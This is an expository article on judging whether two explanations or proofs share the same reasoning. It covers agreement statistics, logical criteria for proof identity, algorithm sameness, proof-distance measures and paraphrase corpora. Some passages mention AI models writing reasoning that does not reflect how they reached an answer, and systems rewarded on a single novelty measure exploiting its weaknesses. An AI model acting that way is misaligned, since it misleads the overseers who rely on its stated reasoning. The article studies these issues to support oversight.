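# How reliably people and machines can judge that two explanations express the same reasoning

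## What is being judged and how agreement is measured

An explanation, which some researchers call a rationale, is a text that gives reasons for an answer. A same-reasoning judgment is a decision about whether two explanations rest on the same considerations, linked in the same way. A teacher makes one when comparing a student's working with a model solution. An engineer makes one when comparing an AI system's written reasoning with a reference explanation, meaning a text, solution or list of points that the engineer trusts. To find out how well people or machines make these judgments, researchers usually give the same pairs of texts to several raters and count how often the verdicts match. This count depends heavily on which question the raters were answering, and it is easy to misread.

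Asking whether two explanations express the same reasoning can mean very different things, as a simple arithmetic example shows. Three people want to show that 91 is not prime. A writes "91 is 7 times 13". B writes "it is the product of seven and thirteen". C writes "91 is 10² − 3², so it is (10 − 3)(10 + 3)". B paraphrases A, while C finds the same two factors by another method.

### Four questions that studies often merge

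All three writers reach the same conclusion. Anyone who compares only final answers will treat them as identical.

A and B also have the same meaning. A paraphrase is a text with approximately the same meaning as another but in different words. In *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus*, Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues (2021) had annotators (the people who label items for a study) test for this by asking whether either text could replace the other in any reasonable context without changing the meaning. A and B pass this test, but A and C fail it because C introduces a difference of squares that is not in A. Kanerva and colleagues marked separately any pair in which the more general text can replace the more detailed one but not the other way round.

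Considerations are the facts or premises on which an explanation rests. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) counts two rationales as matching when they rely on the same underlying consideration, even if the wording differs. Annotators in that study decided whether a text or a picture supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open, and they explained each decision. Some annotators gave the same verdict for different reasons. More rarely, in 14 of 850 pairs of explanations, they relied on the same consideration but gave different verdicts. In one such pair, both explanations depended on whether anything placed the scene in Colorado. The first kind of mismatch seems to be the more common one. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators who gave the same type of reason were very likely to choose the same label, but those who chose the same label often gave different types of reason,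 so a shared conclusion is weak evidence of shared considerations.

Whether A and C share their considerations depends on how a reader counts them. Both rely on the fact that 7 × 13 = 91, but C also uses an algebraic identity. A reader who asks what makes 91 composite will answer yes, while a reader who lists everything C uses will answer "in part". Fermat's little theorem gives a clearer contrast. If 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 91, but it leaves 64. This proves that 91 is composite without naming a factor.

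An explanation's method is how it gets from the considerations to the conclusion. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use, how they set up the problem, or the viewpoint they take, as with coordinate and synthetic geometry. C sets up the problem differently from A, so it uses a different method.

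| Question | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion? | Yes | Yes |
| Same meaning? | Yes | No |
| Same considerations? | Yes | In part |
| Same method? | Yes | No |

Judges asked whether two solutions use the "same method" can still define a method more finely or more coarsely. Suppose two students solve a pair of linear equations, one by substitution and the other by elimination. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) uses a language-model judge, meaning a language model prompted to make a judgment that a human rater would otherwise make. The judge's instructions list this contrast as superficial. Under the instructions in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), two solutions that share a general approach still count as different if they differ meaningfully in steps crucial to the solution, and the two students' solutions could well qualify.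 Neither rule is a mistake, but judges following different rules will disagree even if they apply them carefully.

### Why overseers care about considerations and method

Someone overseeing an AI system often needs to compare the reasons behind conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves. If one system rejects a loan because of the applicant's debts and another rejects it because of the applicant's neighbourhood, only their reasons distinguish them. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) point out that users, educators, auditors and automated monitors all read and act on the reasoning a model writes out. They gave the same problems to six language models in seven languages and found that the written steps often differed in content and order even when both answers were correct.

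Comparing answers also cannot reveal a mistake that two responses share. Sun and colleagues examined English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs with matching answers, of which 11,176 shared the right answer and 225 shared a wrong one. The quarter of pairs with the least similar steps contained 44% of the shared errors, compared with the 25% expected in a random quarter. Much of that excess came from hard problems, on which steps differ more and errors are more common. So a difference in reasoning can help an overseer decide what to check first, but it is poor evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

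Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what led to the answer. Comparing two texts cannot establish it. A model could retrieve "91 is not prime" from memory and then print A's sentence as a justification, and the sentence would still match a reference explanation perfectly. Sun and colleagues explicitly leave faithfulness aside. Researchers who study it disagree about what to measure. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) distinguishes a text that only mentions an influence from one that presents the answer as depending on it. It also cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness has several valid definitions.

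### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two raters read 100 pairs of explanations and mark each pair "same" or "different". Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which their marks coincide. It can mislead badly, because raters who ignore the texts will still agree some of the time. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of notes from the University of York, gives an example in which two observers' ratings are statistically independent but coincide for 68% of subjects. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives a more extreme example, a text of over 19,000 words in which about 200 belong to passages where an author renames a gene. Two annotators could each mark 200 words as part of such passages, with none in common, and still agree on about 98% of the text.

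Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement to expect by chance. Then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater called the same share of pairs "different" as before but chose those pairs at random. If one rater calls a share p of the pairs different and the other a share q, then chance agreement is P_e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance.

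Two raters can reach 90% agreement on 100 pairs when each calls 50 pairs different, or when each calls only 5 different and they never pick the same ones.

| Each rater calls "different" | Both say "different" | Both say "same" | Raters split | P_o | P_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 pairs, no overlap | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

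The raters in the lower row agree so often only because both nearly always say "same". Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of items given that label by one rater that the other rater also gives it. In the lower row that proportion is zero, because the raters never both said "different" about the same pair.

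Statisticians have long called it a paradox that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified, since raters who cannot agree on the rare category have not shown that they can tell the categories apart. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, consider it a flaw and recommend a different statistic, B, which stays closer to raw agreement. For the lower row of the table, B is about 0.90 and kappa is −0.05. Kappa is the more useful of the two for anyone trying to find the pairs that differ.

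In real data, raw agreement and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can rank two results in opposite orders. Young compared two automatic classifiers, each deciding whether a model's stated reasoning acknowledged a hint in the prompt. The classifiers agreed in 82.3% of cases on one type of hint, with a kappa of 0.35, and in 80.8% on another, with a kappa of 0.42.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

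α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement to expect by chance. Alpha estimates chance from all the raters' labels pooled together, whereas kappa keeps a separate estimate for each rater. With two raters, two labels and no gaps in the data, the formula reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1)·d / (n₀·n₁),

where n is the total number of labels, d the number of items on which the raters differ, and n₀ and n₁ the number of times each label occurs. Krippendorff's own example has two observers who judge ten items and differ on four. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so α = 1 − (19 × 4)/(14 × 6), or about 0.10, although the observers agree on 60% of the items. For the two rows in the table above, alpha comes out almost the same as kappa, at 0.80 and −0.05.

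Alpha is more useful with messier data because it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On a graded scale, it can also count small disagreements less than large ones. In Krippendorff's worked example, the same labels from four observers give an alpha of 0.74 if the five values are treated as unrelated categories and 0.82 if they are treated as ranks. Sun and colleagues asked bilingual annotators to rate the equivalence of two pieces of reasoning on a three-point scale. Using the version of alpha for ranks, they obtained 0.41 for English–Chinese and 0.58 for English–Spanish, with 60 pairs in each set.

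### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree, and validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Kappa and alpha between raters measure only reliability. Two raters who both decide by counting shared words would agree on every pair and have a kappa of 1, but both would call A and B different because the two sentences share almost no words. Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. Disagreement does count against validity, because if raters applying the same instructions cannot agree, some of them must be wrong or the instructions do not fit the material.

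Agreement counts for less when the raters are not independent. Artstein and Poesio cite requirements from content analysis, the field where alpha originated: written instructions fixed in advance, stated criteria for choosing raters, and raters who do not confer. Long-term collaborators are a poor choice because their agreement may come from knowing the purpose of the research.

Kappa also depends on whose labels are compared. Kanerva and colleagues report two values for the same labels, 0.62 between individual annotators and a consensus, and 0.41 between one annotator and another. The consensus was based on the annotators' own labels, with the whole team settling conflicts in a meeting, so the higher figure partly measures how well annotators agree with their own earlier decisions. The lower figure is the better estimate of how far two people working independently would agree.

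Judgments that two explanations express the same reasoning can't be checked against anything as solid as the independent laboratory evidence that can often confirm a blood test result. Researchers usually rely instead on a panel's agreed label, or on pairs they deliberately built to match or differ. Both depend on someone first deciding which of the four questions to ask.

### How the choice of pairs changes the score

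A study's score depends on its pairs as well as its raters, partly because of the base rate, the share of pairs in a set that truly differ. Shankar and Bangdiwala held accuracy fixed, varied the base rate and found that kappa changed with it. Two raters who each judge 95% of the differing pairs and 95% of the matching pairs correctly, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 90.5% of pairs whatever the base rate. But their kappa is 0.81 if half the pairs differ, 0.45 if 5% differ and 0.25 if 2% differ. If real differences are scarce in a random sample of explanations, the same raters will have a much lower kappa on it than on a balanced set. Scarcity also raises the share of false alarms among the pairs a judge flags as different.

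Many studies do not sample pairs at random. Kanerva and colleagues had annotators pick out promising candidates by hand, and 98% of the pairs in their corpus are paraphrases at least in context. Lee and colleagues balanced their sample by keeping a mathematics problem only if its solutions could form two pairs with the same approach and two with different approaches. Annotators agreed on 80% of the 80 pairs, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.60 if they used both labels about equally often. If each annotator had called only a tenth of the pairs different, the expected agreement by chance would have been 82%, so 80% agreement would have been no better than chance.

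Agreement also varies with difficulty. Within that small set, it was 91% on intermediate algebra, 67% on geometry, and 67% on counting and probability. On the same assumption about label use, kappa would be about 0.82 for intermediate algebra and 0.34 for each of the other two subjects. All these figures are for one definition of "same approach" and one set of instructions.

Easy contrasts in a set can also hide failure on the hard ones. Artstein describes four annotators who rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.79 over all replies, but only 0.10, close to chance, on the replies in which the character dodged the question, which made up about half the data. The overall score was high because the annotators could tell a good direct answer from an evasion. Artstein also constructs an example in which alpha is 0.06 for one group of sentences and 0.19 for another,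 but 0.70 for the two combined. The same thing would happen in a study that mixed pairs like A and C with pairs about unrelated subjects. Raters would easily separate the unrelated pairs, so the pooled score would be a poor measure of agreement on the near misses, which are the pairs an overseer most needs someone to judge. Artstein recommends reporting agreement for each homogeneous part of the data as well as for the whole.

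### Verbal bands for kappa

Authors often translate kappa into words. The most common scale comes from medical statistics:

| Kappa | Usual label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

The boundaries of these bands, such as 0.60 and 0.80, are conventions with no mathematical basis. Other fields are stricter. According to Artstein and Poesio, computational linguists adopted a rule from content analysis that treats values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions, and Krippendorff later called even 0.8 a fairly low standard. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on the medical scale but too low for even tentative conclusions on the content analysis scale. After surveying a decade of practice, Artstein and Poesio describe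 choosing an adequate level for a given purpose as "little more than a black art".

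## Whether there is one correct answer to when two arguments are the same

Raters who compare explanations can be right or wrong only if each pair has a correct label. Mathematics is the most promising place to look for such labels, because a logician can write out every premise and step of a proof and a computer can check it. If experts cannot say when two such proofs are the same argument, we should not expect a more precise answer for explanations in ordinary prose, such as two paragraphs about a loan application.

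David Hilbert raised the question in 1900. He drafted a 24th problem for the Paris lecture in which he presented 23 open problems, but left it out, and the historian Rüdiger Thiele later found it in Hilbert's notebooks. Hilbert wanted criteria for the simplest proof of a theorem. He added that anyone with two proofs should keep working until they have reduced one to the other or found which different premises and aids the proofs use. In Straßburger's translation in *The Problem of Proof Identity*, Hilbert says that "the whole area lying between these two routes must be investigated".

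Logicians have two serious proposals for when two proofs are the same, and both fall between two simple criteria that are of little use. The looser criterion counts proofs as the same whenever they prove the same theorem, which makes every proof that 91 is not prime the same proof. The stricter one requires proofs to match symbol for symbol, so renaming a variable creates a new proof.

### Removing detours

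Dag Prawitz proposed a criterion for when two derivations represent the same proof around 1970. Suppose someone proves that the product of any two whole numbers greater than 1 is not prime, and then applies this to 7 and 13. The argument takes a detour through a general statement to reach a single case. Prawitz's procedure removes the detour by applying the general argument directly to the two numbers. 7 divides 91, and 7 is neither 1 nor 91, so 91 is not prime. A derivation with no detours left is in normal form. Prawitz conjectured that two derivations represent the same proof exactly when such conversions, made in either direction, turn one into the other. In logics where every derivation has exactly one normal form, this means that the two derivations have the same normal form.

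The proposal has strong support from other areas of mathematics. In *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, Došen points out that the same equivalence appears in the theory of functions and in category theory, where mathematicians arrived at it for reasons unrelated to proofs. He compares this to the way different definitions of a computable function all turned out to cover the same functions.

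But removing detours can also remove things readers value. The logician Solomon Feferman objected that the version with the general statement contains more information. In the example above, it would also settle 77 and 85. Prawitz replied that he regarded a proof as the result of applying certain operations to reach an end result, not as a collection of sentences. Size is a more serious problem. Lemmas are detours too, and a proof that fits on a page can have a normal form too big to fit in the universe. Straßburger (2006), in *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs*, doubts that any working mathematician would call that proof and its normal form the same, since finding the right lemmas is most of a mathematician's work.

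### Generalising as far as the rules allow

Joachim Lambek suggested the second criterion at about the same time. Generalising a derivation means replacing its letters with different ones wherever the rules of inference still permit it. Two derivations have the same generality if they can always be generalised to the same premises and conclusion. In Lambek's example, two derivations conclude p from the premise "p and p", one by taking the left half of the premise and the other by taking the right half. The first generalises to a derivation of p from "p and q", and the second to a derivation of q from "p and q". The conclusions now differ, so the two derivations are different proofs under this criterion. Prawitz's criterion also separates them, because neither contains a detour and they use different rules.

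The criteria conflict once arguments use "if" as well as "and". Suppose two writers want to prove "if p then p, and if p then p". One proves "if p then p" once, as a lemma, and uses it for both halves. The other proves each half separately. Replacing each use of the lemma with its proof gives the second writer's derivation, so the two derivations have the same normal form. But only the second generalises to "if p then p, and if q then q", because both halves of the first come from one lemma. They are therefore different proofs by Lambek's criterion. Conversely, Došen reports that some derivations with different normal forms are the same by the generality criterion.

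Whether the criteria conflict at all depends on how generality is defined. Došen defines it by linking occurrences of the same letter. Straßburger defines it through categories instead, and on that definition the two criteria agree for all of intuitionistic propositional logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Pistone (2021), in *A New Conjecture about Identity of Proofs*, follows Došen in treating the criteria as sometimes incompatible.

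Classical logic, which Straßburger calls the logic of everyday reasoning, is harder still. Given any two derivations of B from A, f and g, we can weaken f so that it concludes "B or C", where C is an irrelevant statement, and add C to g as an assumption that g never uses. Joining the two through C gives a single derivation of B from A. Since neither f nor g depends on C, removing the detour through it can leave either one. If removing a detour never changes which proof one has, then f and g are both the same proof as the joined derivation, so all derivations of B from A count as the same proof. The generality criterion avoids this result, because the joined derivation can have more links than either part. But when Došen wrote in 2003, nobody had extended that criterion beyond propositional logic, which has no way to express "every number".

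The same question arises in practice with automated provers. In *Proof identity for mere mortals*, Alama (2014) had a prover list every proof it could find of a small theorem in algebra, and it returned 374. The two shortest had 20 lines each and shared all but two of them. Alama judged them "probably the same" because, in that problem, one of the two labels involved was the negation of the other. For another theorem, the prover found eight proofs with all 16 available premises. When Alama kept only the six premises that were needed, there were exactly five proofs.

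### The case that no definition will do

Computer scientists have an almost identical problem with algorithms. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation for when two programs express the same algorithm. An equivalence relation sorts things into separate groups. Everything is equivalent to itself, equivalence holds in both directions, and if X is equivalent to Y and Y to Z, then X is equivalent to Z. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no such relation exists.

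Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The version in most textbooks divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple in place of the remainder. All three find that the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7.

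| Version | Numbers produced on the way |
|---|---|
| Division | 21, 14, 7, 0 |
| Subtraction | 56, 21, 14, 7, 7 |
| Nearest multiple | 14, 7, 0 |

Reasonable people can disagree about whether the first two are the same algorithm. Subtraction takes several steps to do what division does in one, and it suits a child who has not yet learned to divide. Yet mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. Blass and colleagues also expect people's interests to affect the answer. For example, they expect someone who invents an algorithm to be more inclined than someone who modifies it to call the two versions the same.

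The answer can also depend on the level of detail. On a very simple computer that stores numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can become the same program when written out at that level. Anyone comparing them must therefore first decide how much of the computer's workings to consider.

The second difficulty is that the answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose one program feeds its output into another. A programmer can store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but takes memory, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which saves memory but takes longer. The difference is an implementation detail when time and memory are plentiful, but under strict limits only one of the two may work. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method to polynomials will care about neither time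 nor memory, only the underlying idea that division always leaves a remainder smaller than the divisor.

Blass and colleagues then find that a problem remains even when one person judges sameness for one purpose. Blass sorts exam papers by splitting them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks. If every stack holds a single paper, this is the standard mergesort algorithm. If there is only one stack, it is insertion sort, which textbooks treat as a different algorithm. Making the stacks slightly larger seems to be a matter of convenience that leaves the algorithm the same. But if sameness is an equivalence relation, a chain of these small changes would make mergesort the same algorithm as insertion sort.

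This argument rests on examples and does not rule out a stipulated boundary. Someone could declare that sorting stacks of up to ten papers counts as mergesort and sorting larger ones does not. That rule would be precise, but nothing in the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm" favours ten over eleven. Many definitions could therefore be usable, but the examples make it hard to believe that one of them is the correct one.

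### How far the case carries over to explanations

Blass and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse for ideas expressed in ordinary language than for programs. They could fix a precise set of programs to compare, but the corresponding set for ideas would be something like all English texts, and they describe the ways a text can express an idea as "entirely out of control".

Wagner (2026), in *This proof which is not one*, compares several proofs that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and finds a respectable argument both for and against calling nearly any two of them the same. One proof is a picture of a square built from L-shaped strips of 1, 3, 5 and more blocks. Another uses induction, adding one odd number at a time. A third counts pairs of coordinates, grouped exactly like the strips in the picture. The third looks like a faithful translation of the first, except that nothing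 about pairs of numbers is visibly square. It looks different from the second, but the facts it relies on also need induction.

Professional mathematicians have the same trouble when more is at stake. Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono published a proof of Arnold's conjecture in 1996. After a long online debate in 2012, Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim published a revised version. Fukaya thought it differed only in minor technicalities, while others thought the clarifications were too substantial to dismiss. Fukaya's view is what Blass and colleagues would expect from an original author.

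Whether two arguments count as the same can also depend on why someone is comparing them. Hilbert imagined a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, where each guest moves along one room to make space for a new arrival. Wagner compares this with a 14th-century argument by Thomas Bradwardine, who assigned infinitely many souls to infinitely many bodies and then reassigned them so that they filled only some of the bodies. Many readers would call the reasoning the same, although Hilbert was illustrating a property of infinite sets and Bradwardine concluded that infinite collections cannot exist, because a part would equal the whole. A historian of ideas will treat them as different arguments, while a mathematics teacher may well not. The pairs of annotators who relied on the same consideration but gave opposite verdicts faced the same choice.

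The argument from small changes carries over less cleanly. A chain of five explanations can link A's proof that 91 is not prime to C's:

1. 91 is 7 × 13.
2. 91 is 7 × 13, and both factors are 3 away from 10.
3. 91 is (10 − 3)(10 + 3).
4. 91 is (10 − 3)(10 + 3), which equals 10² − 3².
5. 91 is 10² − 3², so it is (10 − 3)(10 + 3).

Each change looks small, but the first and last explanations use different methods. One reader might place the break at the final step, where the difference of squares is first used to find the factors rather than mentioned afterwards. Another might place it at the third line, where 10 enters the calculation. Unlike stacks of exam papers, explanations often have a few natural places to draw the line, though readers will not all choose the same one. The chain still matters when someone sorts a large set of explanations by matching them in pairs, because if every neighbouring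 pair is judged "same", the first and last explanations end up in one group although nobody compared them directly.

Even so, Blass and colleagues accept that some pairs of proofs are clearly the same and others clearly different, with a gray area between. Rejecting an applicant because of their debts clearly involves different reasoning from rejecting them because of their neighbourhood, on almost any definition.

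### Measuring how far apart two proofs are

If there is no one correct way to divide arguments into same and different, it may help to ask how far apart they are. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) defines 19 measures of distance and tries them on five proofs that there are infinitely many primes. All five are computer-checked formal proofs that draw on one shared library of lemmas.

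- **Euclid.** Suppose a finite list contains every prime. Multiply the primes together and add 1. The smallest prime factor of the result must be on the list, so it divides two consecutive numbers, which is impossible.
- **Euclid rewritten.** The same construction first proves a lemma, that every finite set of primes misses one, and the theorem follows from it.
- **Euclid in finer steps.** This spells out one step of the original, that a prime on the list divides the product.
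- **Goldbach.** No two of the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on (each is 1 more than a repeatedly squared 2) share a prime factor, so together they need more primes than any finite list can hold.
- **Furstenberg.** This proof uses topology. It treats sets built from arithmetic progressions as "open", shows that a finite list of primes would make the set {1, −1} open, and notes that a nonempty open set must be infinite.

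Nikolaou labelled the three versions of Euclid's proof "the same", Goldbach's proof "similar" and Furstenberg's "very dissimilar". These are his own judgments, and he chose famous proofs so that few people would dispute the labels.

The 19 measures belong to six families. Syntactic measures count the edits that turn one written proof into another. Structural measures compare vocabulary, or how the parts of the conclusion connect to the lemmas. Dependency and resource measures mostly compare the results each proof relies on, directly or indirectly. Semantic measures run the proofs as programs and compare what they compute. Information-theoretic measures test how much one proof helps to compress the other. Measures in the last family, which Nikolaou calls higher-categorical, count the rewriting steps between two proofs or find the level of abstraction at which they merge. Two of the 19 are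 graded versions of the older criteria. The graded version of Prawitz's criterion uses the edits between the proofs' normal forms, and the graded version of Lambek's uses their patterns of links.

The table gives six of the measures as similarity to Euclid's proof, where 1 means identical.

| What the measure compares | Euclid rewritten | Finer steps | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
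| Proofs as written | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Normal forms | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Links between conclusion and lemmas | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Results relied on | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Prime found when run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Informal text, by compression | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Counting edits to the proofs as written is useless here, since rewriting Euclid's proof takes about as many edits as replacing it with a different proof. Comparing normal forms shows that the rewrite is the same proof, but it also places Furstenberg's proof slightly closer to Euclid's than Goldbach's is. The measure based on links and the measure based on the results each proof relies on both give Nikolaou's order.

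The measure based on results divides the number of results that both proofs rely on by the number that at least one relies on. Euclid's proof shares nine results with Goldbach's, out of 21 in total, and nine with Furstenberg's, out of 27. Furstenberg's proof scores as more distant from Euclid's only because it relies on more results that Euclid's does not.

The semantic measures give almost the opposite order. Each proof shows that a finite list cannot contain every prime, so Nikolaou could apply it to an actual list to find a missing prime. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's proof produces 211, which is their product plus 1. Furstenberg's topological proof also produces 211, and Goldbach's produces 17. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs gave the same prime for all 1,024 sets formed from the first ten primes. In this sense Furstenberg's proof contains Euclid's, as the mathematician Idris Mercer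 had already shown by hand.

That result depends on one choice. Furstenberg's proof states that an open set contains arbitrarily large numbers but doesn't specify which one to take. Nikolaou's program took the first suitable number in a progression. When he had it take the second, Furstenberg's proof gave 13 instead of 7 for the list 2 and 3, and it went from agreeing with Euclid's proof on every case in the test to agreeing on none. Nikolaou defends the first number as the standard choice, which is reasonable, but the proof doesn't require it.

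Two people could also apply Prawitz's criterion correctly to the same pair of proofs and reach opposite answers, depending on whether they expand the lemmas. Straßburger notes that removing all the lemmas from Furstenberg's proof leaves Euclid's. In Nikolaou's system, the two proofs' normal forms remain far apart, because the system removes detours within a proof but does not expand the library's lemmas.

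### The same test in a working proof library

A hand-built library might favour some measures, so Nikolaou repeated the study in Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, using its large public library, Mathlib. He used 19 proofs of three theorems: that there are infinitely many primes, that √2 is irrational, and the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers. He carried over or adapted most of the measures, 18 in total.

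The normal forms of a proof and its rewritten version never matched, for any of the three theorems. Lean expands users' short commands into full proofs, and small differences in the commands produce proofs with different structures. Normal forms failed as a test of identity but still ranked proofs well, with an average similarity to the original of 0.81 for rewrites, 0.40 for "similar" proofs and 0.14 for "dissimilar" ones. Lean's own test of identity fails in the opposite way, because it treats any two proofs of the same theorem as equal.

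Nikolaou concludes that the measures based on dependencies match intuition best. They scored every rewrite as identical and met more of his ten requirements for a good measure than any other. For overlap in the results that proofs rely on, the averages were 1.00 for rewrites, 0.66 for "similar" proofs and 0.45 for "dissimilar" ones. The group averages fell in the expected order on all three theorems, but the individual proofs all did so only for √2. Furstenberg's proof scored 0.70 against Euclid's, higher than the 0.66 for a "similar" proof that cites the library's own version of Euclid's argument. For the sum formula, one "dissimilar" proof scored 0.75 and the "similar" one 0.57.

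A proof that cites a lemma looks different from one that spells out the same idea, and Nikolaou calls this problem of detail the hard one. Citation can also hide a connection. One of the "dissimilar" proofs about primes shows that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … over all primes grows without limit. In Mathlib, that result depends on Euclid's theorem itself, nine links down. The dependency measures count that link as one among thousands.

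These results are weaker evidence about explanations in ordinary language. Nikolaou applied only one measure to ordinary prose, the one in the last row of the table, and it mostly tracked wording. A near-copy of Euclid's text scored 0.83, but a genuine rewrite scored 0.31, barely above Goldbach's proof. The other measures require someone to extract the steps, terms or cited results, and people can disagree about those too. The reference order is also one person's opinion. Nikolaou has prepared a survey in which mathematicians would rate 51 pairs from 1 ("the same proof") to 7 ("completely different proofs"), but has not yet collected any ratings.

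### Grading sameness and fixing the purpose

Measuring the distance between arguments answers the argument from small changes. Ten steps of 0.05 can add up to 0.5, so the first and last versions can be far apart even though each is close to the next. A yes-or-no answer still requires a cut-off, which is as arbitrary as the size of Blass's stacks, but a study can state its cut-off and report results for pairs near it separately.

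Scoring how similar two proofs are still leaves the answer dependent on purpose, because different measures rank the same proofs differently. Nikolaou therefore recommends replacing the single score with a profile that records whether two proofs have the same normal form, whether they rely on the same results and whether they compute the same thing. He adds that systems rewarded for novelty on any single measure would learn to exploit its weaknesses.

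For most comparisons of explanations, it is simpler to decide first what the comparison is for. A teacher who wants to know whether a student can use the difference of squares has to treat A and C as different. Someone who only needs a checkable reason why 91 is not prime can treat them as the same. Both of these people have a question with a mostly clear answer, even though "is it the same argument?" had none. The level of detail also has to be decided, including for automatic metrics that match a solution step by step against a model solution, because someone has to choose what counts as a step.

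Some logicians still hope for a general answer. Straßburger thinks proof identity is a mathematical problem with a mathematical solution. He says a good criterion should be quick to check, never equate proofs of vastly different length, handle unfinished proofs, and not depend on the notation. Došen suggests that real proofs may be hard to compare because of the "sheer quantity" of detail in formalising them. Wagner doubts that any criterion would suit all the contexts in which people ask whether two proofs are the same, and prefers to think of a proof as a loose network of related presentations. The comparison of Euclid and Furstenberg favours Wagner's view. Nikolaou had already formalised both proofs, and a computer had checked them against the same library of lemmas, yet whether they matched still depended on which features one compared, the concepts they used or the primes they produced.

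A 2026 dispute shows why the answer can matter. In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by finding a case in which a smooth flow under an outside force breaks down in finite time. Shortly before, the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with several AI models, had obtained a related result for the Euler equations, also with an outside force. According to Nikolaou, the dispute is about who came first, whether one effort built on the other, and whether a user's exchanges with an AI product could have informed a competitor's model. Both sides trace the strategy to earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says its proof is different, and in particular that its own Euler result needs no outside force.

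Because the theorems differ, a comparison would have to distinguish similar methods from similar subject matter, and none of Nikolaou's measures reliably detects the same idea in proofs of different theorems. Even with better measures, close similarity could come from either copying or the shared source. A clear difference at the levels that matter would be evidence of independence, but neither result would establish who came first.

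## Annotation studies of paraphrase

People often agree about things they cannot define, so they may judge sameness reliably even without one correct definition. Paraphrase is the easiest case to test because the texts are usually single sentences and annotators judge only their meaning. If careful readers disagree about single sentences, they are unlikely to agree more about whole explanations.

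### The Microsoft corpus

*Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005) describes a collection of 5,801 sentence pairs that Microsoft released for research. The sentences come from news stories that different outlets ran about the same events. Simple filters kept pairs that shared at least three words but differed by at least eight word edits. A classifier then picked out likely paraphrases, and Dolan and Brockett set it to accept too many so that the collection would include near misses.

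Two judges independently decided whether the sentences in each pair were "semantically equivalent", and a third judge settled disagreements. The final labels were "equivalent" for 67% of the pairs. The first two judges agreed on 84% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.62. If each had labeled about 67% of the pairs equivalent, they would have agreed on about 56% by chance.

The judges worked to a loose standard. They had to decide whether two sentences, at a high level, "mean the same thing". Both judges accepted a pair reporting that Charles O. Prince would succeed a Mr. Weill, though only one of the sentences added that Prince was Weill's longtime confidant. Dolan and Brockett also give four sentences about scientists decoding the genome of the organism that causes sudden oak death, and say that any two of them would pass. Only one of the four mentions that the disease has killed tens of thousands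 of trees in California, and only one names the institute that did the work.

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and a strict definition of paraphrase requires entailment in both directions. Dolan and Brockett say that most of their equivalent pairs show only "mostly bidirectional entailments", because one sentence contains something the other lacks. They chose this looser standard because requiring full entailment would have left them with almost identical pairs, such as two sentences that differ mainly in using "but" or "however".

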